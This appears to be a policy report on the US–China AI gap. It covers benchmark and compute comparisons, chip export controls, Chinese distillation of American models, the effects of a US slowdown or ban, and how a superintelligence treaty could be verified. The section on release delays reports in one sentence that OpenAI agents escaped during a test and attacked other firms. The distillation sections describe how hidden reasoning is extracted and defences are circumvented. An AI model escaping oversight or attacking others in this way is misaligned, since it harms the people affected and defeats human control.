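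In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Kimi K3 did worse than the best American models on the hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved breaking into browser software, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 on average, and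 Kimi K3 in none.

By late November few people were saying that the US lead had disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that somewhat disadvantaged Chinese models. The same article cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine.

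### Why a gap of 3 percent can be a gap of seven months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the two scores behind this figure, 1,503 and 1,464. They come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena scores work like chess ratings, which have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any model having changed. The 39-point gap is meaningful, however, because the usual rating formula implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

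China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to around 3%, "the lowest on record". Stanford's March figure was lower, so the newspaper either used a different measure or was mistaken.

How many months a gap in scores represents depends on how fast scores rise. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. The 8.7-point gap is less than 6%, but at 14 points a year it amounts to about seven and a half months of progress.

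Some tests have also become too easy to separate the models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 97.8% of the problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, slightly more than Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, it scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. The choice of test can therefore make China appear to have caught up or to be far behind. Overall, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 resembled an American model six months older.

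Progress also comes in jumps, so a lag measured in months is less reliable than it sounds. Epoch AI (2026) found that open-weight models, whoever made them, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take seven months. The two figures can differ because the lag in months measures the time since closed models first reached the open model's level, while the gap in points measures how far ahead closed models are now. If an American company made a big leap tomorrow, the gap in points would widen at once, but the lag in months would grow only as time passed without a Chinese model matching it.

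Release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk would add two months to the lead for this, though that is one writer's personal estimate. Together, these measurements suggest a lead of four to nine months. If American development stopped completely and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, they would catch up in less than a year.

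### Compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) of the research organisation Forethought argues that the focus should be on compute, the real American advantage, rather than on the lead in months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. A country with more chips can run more experiments at once and, as AI takes over more of the research, run more AI systems as researchers. Research is hard to divide up, however, so its speed increases less than compute does. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute would do research only about 1.9 times as fast.

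The other often-quoted ratio, 16 to 1, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, it compares the top American laboratories with the Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same number as a ratio between the two countries, which is probably a mistake. A country's total includes chips used to recommend videos or run a bank's software, and the companies building frontier models have only part of it. If the laboratory and national ratios are both right, the leading American laboratories control a larger share of their country's compute than the Chinese ones do of theirs. The ratio also depends on which laboratories are compared. Parrack's 3.5 to 1 is for one leading American company and one Chinese counterpart.

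Counts also differ in how they treat chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 includes them on the Chinese side. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, counts only the compute China owns and projects that it will be less than 5% of the American total for the year, which puts the US ahead by more than 20 to 1. According to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, IFP thinks remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If a ratio of 9 to 1 included that quarter, leaving it out would raise the ratio to 12 to 1.

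Older estimates of the American lead were lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch figures that put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 70% and China's at 15%, or roughly 5 to 1. The lead may have grown since then, but the counts are too different to be sure.

Estimates of China's AI computing power are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million "H100-equivalents", based on adding up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access. An H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100, a chip the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A second estimate, based on the amount of work Chinese AI systems do, came to 2.8 million, though its author admits to a good deal of guessing. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, the unit ignores memory and software, where Chinese chips are weaker, so it probably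 overstates China's computing power.

### How the export controls work and where they leak

The compute gap is partly a result of American policy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and two other restrictions make it harder for China to produce its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have stopped it from selling them to China since 2019. American rules have also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024. The United States now produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose presenter favours slowing AI down.

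China has much more compute than its own factories could supply because smugglers get chips past the export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Enforcement can work, however. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

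Some chips reach China legally. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100, with a reported limit of 75,000 per customer. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, made for gaming and design, that fall just under the export limits.

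Renting has been the biggest gap in the export controls. Until recently, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could use them in other people's data centres. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on rented servers, planning to bring the finished model home. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

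The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on November 16, 2026, by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which is tiny for a frontier developer. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, unless the recipient is an American company that reports on its chips.

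Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule will not take full effect until February 2027. Zhipu has reportedly already delayed new models because it has less access to chips, though earlier measures against renting may have caused that shortage. Smuggling will be harder to stop. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that Nvidia's B300, which is more advanced than any chip the company is allowed to sell to China, recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

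Anthropic claims that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both the evasion of chip controls and distillation. This is an interested party's forecast, and nobody has yet seen how Chinese developers would fare without either.

### Huawei and the case against controls

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, which are far behind Nvidia's. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 50 quadrillion. Rubin also moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. Huawei cannot get enough memory to compensate by making more chips. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei makes this year contain Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese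 AI compute at the end of 2027.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run inefficient chips. Some people expect this to decide the race, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that China lacks chips and memory, and points out that power is no use without chips.

Critics of the controls say that they speed up China's own chip industry. A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and customers and leads developers to write software for its chips. DeepSeek is already moving its code from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's. *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, by the consultancy Creative Strategies, argues that China will accept slower chips and higher power bills to gain independence, and may build factories before they make commercial sense. Jensen Huang,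 Nvidia's former chief executive, long argued that selling China more chips, which would also have made Nvidia money, would keep its developers on American technology.

Beijing's response to the H200 weakens this argument. The United States offered China a good chip, and Beijing told its companies to wait so that Chinese chipmakers would keep their customers. That suggests China would try to replace American chips with or without the controls, although Beijing may have learned from years of controls not to depend on American suppliers. Either way, the controls hold China back now, and any boost they give its chip industry will take years to arrive. The controls are therefore better suited to protecting a short American pause than a permanent ban.

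### Use in the economy and by the military

A country could have the best models and still benefit less from AI than its rival. The United States is well ahead in revenue, with China's six leading AI companies together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But much of the Chinese industry gives its models away, so revenue understates their use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, although much of that use is hard to track. It also found no American open-weight model that could compete on price and performance.

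Price explains a lot of this. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A business that needs a model to sort invoices has little reason to pay more for one that is seven months ahead. But an American company that runs a free Chinese model gets most of the benefit itself, so these figures are not simple evidence of a Chinese lead.

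China also installs more industrial robots than the United States. Qian cautions that people often mistake plans like China's AI+ policy for achievements. There is no agreed way to express a lead in economic use in months.

Military use is even harder to measure, because the armed forces of both countries keep most of the relevant information secret. Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified. The tests of Kimi K3 suggest an American lead in hacking ability, but they do not show how well either military would use its models. A force that had put last year's model into every unit might be better off than one still testing this year's.

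## What would happen to Chinese AI if the United States stopped or slowed

The American lead is usually measured at about seven months, which scaling01 calls a backward-looking gap. Anyone weighing a ban needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese developers would take to reach today's American level if American developers stopped advancing. That gap is much harder to estimate because it depends on future chips, talent and how much AI helps with research. The two gaps are equal only if Chinese developers would keep up their speed with nobody to follow.

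*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) estimates the effect of an American halt by dividing Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, people and data. The other part comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training materials, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models as assistants. A halt would not affect the homegrown part but would gradually cut off much of the rest.

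### How Chinese companies follow the leader

ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another and, with less wind to face, can keep the same pace with much less effort. The best-documented way to gain this advantage in AI is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions and records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning.

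Distillation saves a great deal of trial and error, as Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains. American companies at the frontier have no better model to copy and have nearly run out of internet text. They now devote more than half of their computing resources to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. A company that distils the finished model gets the successful solutions without having to run the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

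Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks distilling American models matters less than it seems. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, and says copied data mostly gives a model a good start, while the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. China also has plenty of experts who could write training data, though they are slower and more expensive than a model. On this view, losing access to American models would mainly raise Chinese companies' costs. For companies short of chips, however, higher costs probably mean slower progress.

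Followers also need fewer experiments. Epoch AI points out that a company at the frontier has to try many research directions to learn which ones work at scale, while a company further back can see what worked and spend more of its compute on the final model. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to get a follower started. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cites a source in China who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

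Borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Even a company that instantly understood a new American model might need three months to train its own, while the leaders kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need to know.

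Training materials get cheaper over time, too. Reinforcement learning requires "environments", which are sets of tasks whose results can be checked automatically. American laboratories pay a premium for the newest ones, and ChinaTalk says the suppliers often sell them to others months later for far less. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Yao Shunyu did when he left OpenAI for Tencent.

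Theft could do more damage than any of this. A spy who copied a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) would have the whole model at once. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state, and that China could wipe out much or all of the American lead overnight. Halting development would not remove this danger, because existing models could still be stolen.

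Copying by any method can take a company only as far as others have already gone. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, made this point to his AI staff in 2026 when he banned them from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, a Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Anthropic's model, Claude, might keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass it. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

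### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence that Chinese companies were systematically extracting capabilities from their models. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

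The later numbers were much bigger. In June Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In September it said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed over 151 million messages in three months to Alibaba alone. The June and September periods may overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

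Anthropic produced these figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses. SCSP, a Washington think tank, warns that nobody has independently verified them. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a developer learned from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the examples it used in its own experiment. If Anthropic caught all of DeepSeek's exchanges, they can't explain much of its progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* found the likely effect of the campaigns in the first disclosure very mixed, though it acknowledged that the companies may have done much more distillation that nobody detected.

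The Chinese response is that Americans are criminalising normal practice. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique, and Thorbecke's *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (2026) recalls that Elon Musk told an American court that AI companies generally do it. That response may well be right, but a halt would have the same effect on a Chinese company that lost this source of training data, whether or not the company was entitled to it.

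Some Chinese companies may need to distil American models less than others. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, independent start-ups distil because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology groups can get data from their sister businesses. When that article appeared, Anthropic had not accused any of the large groups of distilling Claude. It has since accused Alibaba of the largest campaign, so even a company with plenty of its own data apparently found Claude worth copying.

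American companies have since made copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer. It says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own claims, but Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures might cost it 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests that the company is serious about them.

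Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Chinese customers already reach Claude through resellers known as "transfer stations", some of which sell their users' conversations as training data. ChinaTalk also describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning is even less of an obstacle to copying in programming, because a customer can see which files Claude edits and run the finished code to see whether it works. Programming is also where Chinese companies seem to have copied most and come closest to the Americans.

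If distillation matters as much as Anthropic says, Chinese models should now be falling further behind. A forecast in Tom's Hardware of a nine-month gap rests partly on the new defences against distillation, and DeepSeek is reportedly having to deal with them. But the United States restricted chip rental at about the same time, so a wider gap would not show which measure had caused it.

### How many months distillation is worth

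The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the 16-to-1 compute ratio, has made the most detailed estimate of what distillation contributes. According to ChinaTalk, the institute first estimated that 16 times the compute should put the leading American laboratories about 13 months ahead, judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It then estimated, from limited evidence that includes DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is very close to the measured gap.

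The arithmetic is easier to check in doublings. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a lead in months should grow with the logarithm of the compute ratio. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25 months per doubling. For a ratio of *R* to 1, that gives

lead without distillation ≈ 3.25 × log₂(*R*) months.

The 6.5 months attributed to distillation correspond to two doublings, so 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

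The estimated lead depends a good deal on the compute ratio. The formula gives about 10 months at 9 to 1 and about 7.5 months at 5 to 1. At 5 to 1, compute alone would explain the gap, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain. The 16 to 1 ratio is probably the best for this purpose because it compares laboratories rather than whole countries.

Estimates also differ on how many months of lead a compute advantage provides. Astral Codex Ten equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, 16 times the compute would give a lead of 14 to 29 months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that China would be only three to six months behind with a fifth of the compute, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

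The 6.5-month estimate for distillation is the least certain part. DeepSeek distilled its own large model into a much smaller one and could read all of the large model's reasoning. A company trying to match a rival's best model while much of the reasoning is hidden has a harder task and may gain less from distillation. But the estimate leaves out other forms of fast following. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms together are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them.

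Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The agreement between these estimates is somewhat reassuring, but they are probably not independent because there is so little evidence on the subject.

Others infer the importance of distillation from the timing of releases. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have trailed by a consistent few months since early 2025 because that is how long companies take to copy an American model and release the result. But a constant disadvantage in compute would also produce a constant lag. The gap has not been very steady either. By SCSP's reading of a chart of Epoch AI's index, it grew from about three points in January 2025 to about nine in November.

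China's own inventions must account for some of its progress. AI Under Heaven says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models more efficient. ChinaTalk accepts that they have made important discoveries but doubts that they discover more than American laboratories, which can run many more experiments and also use Chinese discoveries. China would keep its ability to make such discoveries if the United States stopped.

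### If American companies slowed down

ChinaTalk applies these estimates to two policies. In the first, the government restricts the inputs to AI development, for example by capping compute or limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, an American laboratory that gave up half its compute would have a one-time loss of about three months. Giving up three-quarters would set it back 6.5 months, which is nearly the whole lead, but the lead would shrink by less than that because Chinese companies would also have less to copy.

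In the second policy, American companies develop models as fast as before but test them for longer before release. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would go six months without new American models to learn from. Since fast following saves Chinese companies roughly six months, the true gap might stay the same or even widen. American companies would lose revenue, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals.

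However, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, delaying releases does not slow the growth of capabilities. The OpenAI agents that attacked other firms in July escaped during a test, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. Spies could also steal a model before its release. A release delay is one of the least burdensome ways to slow China, but it does little for people who mainly fear losing control of a system inside the laboratory.

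Parrack concludes from the American advantage in compute that the United States has room to pace its AI development, perhaps by capping research compute while companies continue to deploy AI. An American laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute could match the rival's research speed with less than a third of its own chips and devote the rest to safety and security. Parrack also suggests that the laboratory could use twice its rival's research compute and still extend its lead. Its research would then move about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's, if speed rises with compute as Parrack estimates.

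The rest of the argument concerns how many AI workers each country could run. If American and Chinese models were equally good, nine times the compute would let the United States run roughly nine times as many copies. Suppose China had one unit of compute and spent half of it on research, and one American laboratory matched that amount. The United States would have 8.5 of its nine units left to run AI workers, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. If three American laboratories each matched China's research compute, the advantage would still be 15 times.

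Pacing might not even cause a delay. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and Parrack thinks a steadier pace might have avoided some of this. That is a reasonable argument for modest pacing, but it would be hard to extend to a ban.

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool all its chips in a single project while American companies went on competing with each other. At present that would probably not be enough, because each of the American technology giants has a larger stock of advanced computing chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, according to Hindustan Times. But an American company under a strict research cap could use far fewer chips than a pooled Chinese project.

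A failure of export controls would weaken me-too arguments of this kind far more than pooling would, because the United States would have a much smaller compute advantage to draw on. Astral Codex Ten cites an earlier projection by the Institute for Progress that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if the United States allowed large sales of advanced chips. At 2 to 1, American laboratories could give up very little of their advantage before their research fell behind.

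The remaining objection is that the United States might misjudge the pace and accidentally lose its lead in models. Having nine times as many AI workers would give it some protection, but only if quantity can make up for quality. Nine copies of a model that cannot find a security flaw are not much use against one that can. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, published in April 2025, Heim expected Chinese models to catch up that year but thought the United States would keep a strategic advantage because it could run so much more AI. Chinese models did not catch up, so nobody has yet tested whether running more AI would preserve that advantage.

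All this bears on a question that Qian put to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down: how far ahead is far enough? Nobody had a clear answer. The earlier formula for a slowdown can supply one if it also allows for a slower China. If American developers move at a fraction *s* of their former speed and Chinese developers at a fraction *r* of theirs, a lead of *L* months lasts

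*L*/(*r* − *s*) months, provided that *r* is greater than *s*.

If the United States had a seven-month lead and slowed its AI industry to half speed, the lead would last 14 months with China still at full speed. If China fell to three-quarters of its speed because it had less to copy, the lead would last 28 months, and if China also fell to half speed, it would never catch up. Qian doubts that any number would reassure people in Washington, because they keep finding other Chinese strengths to fear. Some would also like to widen the lead through recursive self-improvement, which supporters of pacing want to approach more slowly.

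### If American development stopped

If the United States stops completely, *s* is zero and China catches up after *L*/*r* months. The table shows what would happen at different Chinese speeds, assuming a seven-month American lead. The last two columns measure distance in months of progress at the former pace.

| Chinese speed without a leader (*r*) | China draws level after | Position after two years | Position after five years |
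|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 7 months | China 17 months ahead | China 53 months ahead |
| 0.75 | 9 months | China 11 months ahead | China 38 months ahead |
| 0.5 | 14 months | China 5 months ahead | China 23 months ahead |
| 0.25 | 28 months | China 1 month behind | China 8 months ahead |

The size of the lead is also uncertain. Across the gaps Epoch AI has measured, China at half speed might catch up in as little as eight months or as much as 28. If the United States alone stopped for six months, it would probably still be slightly ahead. If it stopped for a year, it would stay ahead only if China slowed to about half speed. Under a ban with no end date, the United States would lose its lead in every row of the table.

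Nobody knows the value of *r*, and it would probably change during the ban. If American companies kept selling access to their existing models, Chinese developers could keep distilling them and reading American papers until they caught up. So *r* might stay close to 1 for the first several months and fall only once there was nothing left to copy. In that case, the catch-up time of 14 months is too long.

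The Institute for Progress's estimate measures how far behind China would be, so it also doesn't imply that China would move at half speed forever. If China would be 13 months behind on its own efforts, and those efforts advance as quickly as American ones used to, it would reach the level at which the United States stopped within 13 months. It would then continue at full speed, so losing the leader would delay it only once, by about six months.

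China would be permanently slower only if its companies find it much harder to develop new ideas than to use other people's. Comments by Zhang Yiming and Yao Shunyu give this some support, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. But Chinese developers have never been at the frontier of these models, so there is no record of how they perform there, and they might quickly get better at developing new ideas once they had to.

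Premise 2, that China would overtake the United States, is therefore true of a lasting unilateral ban but doubtful for many kinds of slowdown. Evidence that the American lead could survive pacing does not show that it could survive a ban. A permanent ban would give China the lead unless China also stopped or the United States held Chinese progress close to zero by other means. Tighter chip controls could plausibly move China down a row or two in the table, but nobody has shown that they could stop its progress.

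### What else a ban would change

A ban could also affect *r* through the people who build AI. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* says that researchers, including many from China, come to American laboratories for higher pay, more compute and talented colleagues. If the law forbade frontier work, some would leave to continue it elsewhere and take unpublished methods with them. The number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has already fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford figures cited in SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Still, a researcher who went to China would have far fewer chips, and a ban on superintelligence would leave plenty of other AI work in the United States.

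Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, are short of capital as well as compute. A ban would not automatically send them American investment, but it could free up chips. American customers buy most of the chips that export controls keep out of China, and 80,000 Hours notes that Amazon expects to be short of computing power this year and next. If a ban reduced American demand, Nvidia would have more chips left over and a stronger reason to lobby for permission to sell them to China. The US government would then face more pressure to loosen its export controls than it does now.

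The effect also depends on whether American allies join the ban. If they did not, some companies and researchers could move to an allied country and continue there. Chinese developers would slow down less because they could still follow that work, but the leading country might still be a democracy. If the allies did join, Chinese developers would have nobody to copy, and nobody in the alliance would be building anything to stay ahead of them. In either case, the United States would need help from other countries, since the Netherlands controls the sale of the best chipmaking machines and Malaysia has been a major route for smuggled chips.

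Recursive self-improvement could invalidate all these calculations, which assume that each country moves at a steady speed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that laboratories with more compute find better algorithms, and that this advantage will compound as models do more of the research. Suppose automation doubled a laboratory's speed, then doubled it again six months later. In that first year, the laboratory would make as much progress as it used to make in three. A rival that started the year seven months behind and had not yet automated its own research could end it 31 months behind.

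If the United States had stopped just before that point, China might pass it first. China's *r* could then rise well above 1, and the table would understate how far ahead it would get. Astral Codex Ten argues that China's strategy of accepting a lag of a year or two makes sense only if there is no such threshold, since a superintelligent rival would make China's advantage in robots and drones much less impressive. China's chip shortage would slow it here too, because automated researchers need compute both to run and to test their ideas. But a Chinese company could start with the American coding models it had already copied, rather than discover self-improvement from scratch.

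## How a ban could be checked inside China

Inspecting a superintelligence after it is built would be too late, and developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it. An agreement against superintelligence therefore has to limit earlier things that outsiders can observe, mainly chips, training runs and research. Inspectors in China would only have to show that a laboratory had gathered more chips, or used more compute on one model, than the agreement allowed, without having to work out what it hoped to build.

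Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split this work into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country's declared data centres are doing what their owners claim, and that the country has no others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focus mostly on declared data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would more likely use an undeclared one.

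### What one draft agreement would limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete fifteen-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a halt that could last for decades. The treaty's main limits are listed below (10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

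| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could legally train a model equal to DeepSeek-V3 from scratch. That Chinese model, which was still near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep getting more capability out of the same compute. Miotti and his co-authors proposed a ban at a thousand times that limit, 10²⁷ FLOP.

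The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a decision. A new Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, monitor the data centres and propose changes to the limits. In urgent cases its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, lets people train models on scattered chips, or leads to better AI chips. Otherwise, developers could keep improving their models while staying under the compute limit. Applied work such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars would remain legal.

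States that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members. They could still rent monitored chips in member states, unless members forbade that too. States that joined could keep and buy chips under supervision, which gives reluctant governments a reason to sign. If any state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Scher and colleagues admit that no government currently has the political will for such a treaty and that the United States would have to give up its lead.

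### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to trace because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the best chipmaking machines. Inspectors would record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a registered data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving every chip a unique identifier and inspecting factories as well as data centres, which would make it harder for a country to understate how many chips it had made.

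Under the draft treaty, owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had watched it being destroyed, and a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's supply chain. Because each chip has its own record, the method would still work if a violation required fewer chips, although small thefts in transit would be easier to miss. It would not cover chips sold before the agreement.

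### Finding undeclared data centres

To find those older chips, each government would order owners to register them, then check the registrations against several years of sales records. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days, those above 100 within a hundred days, and the rest within two years. Their treaty text allows only 120 days to find them all, which looks unrealistic given the two years in this schedule.

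Washington would not take a Chinese register on trust, so it would also look for data centres itself. It could use satellite images without Beijing's permission. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, but it needs a large array of cooling towers or similar equipment. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,000 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with many of them stands out.

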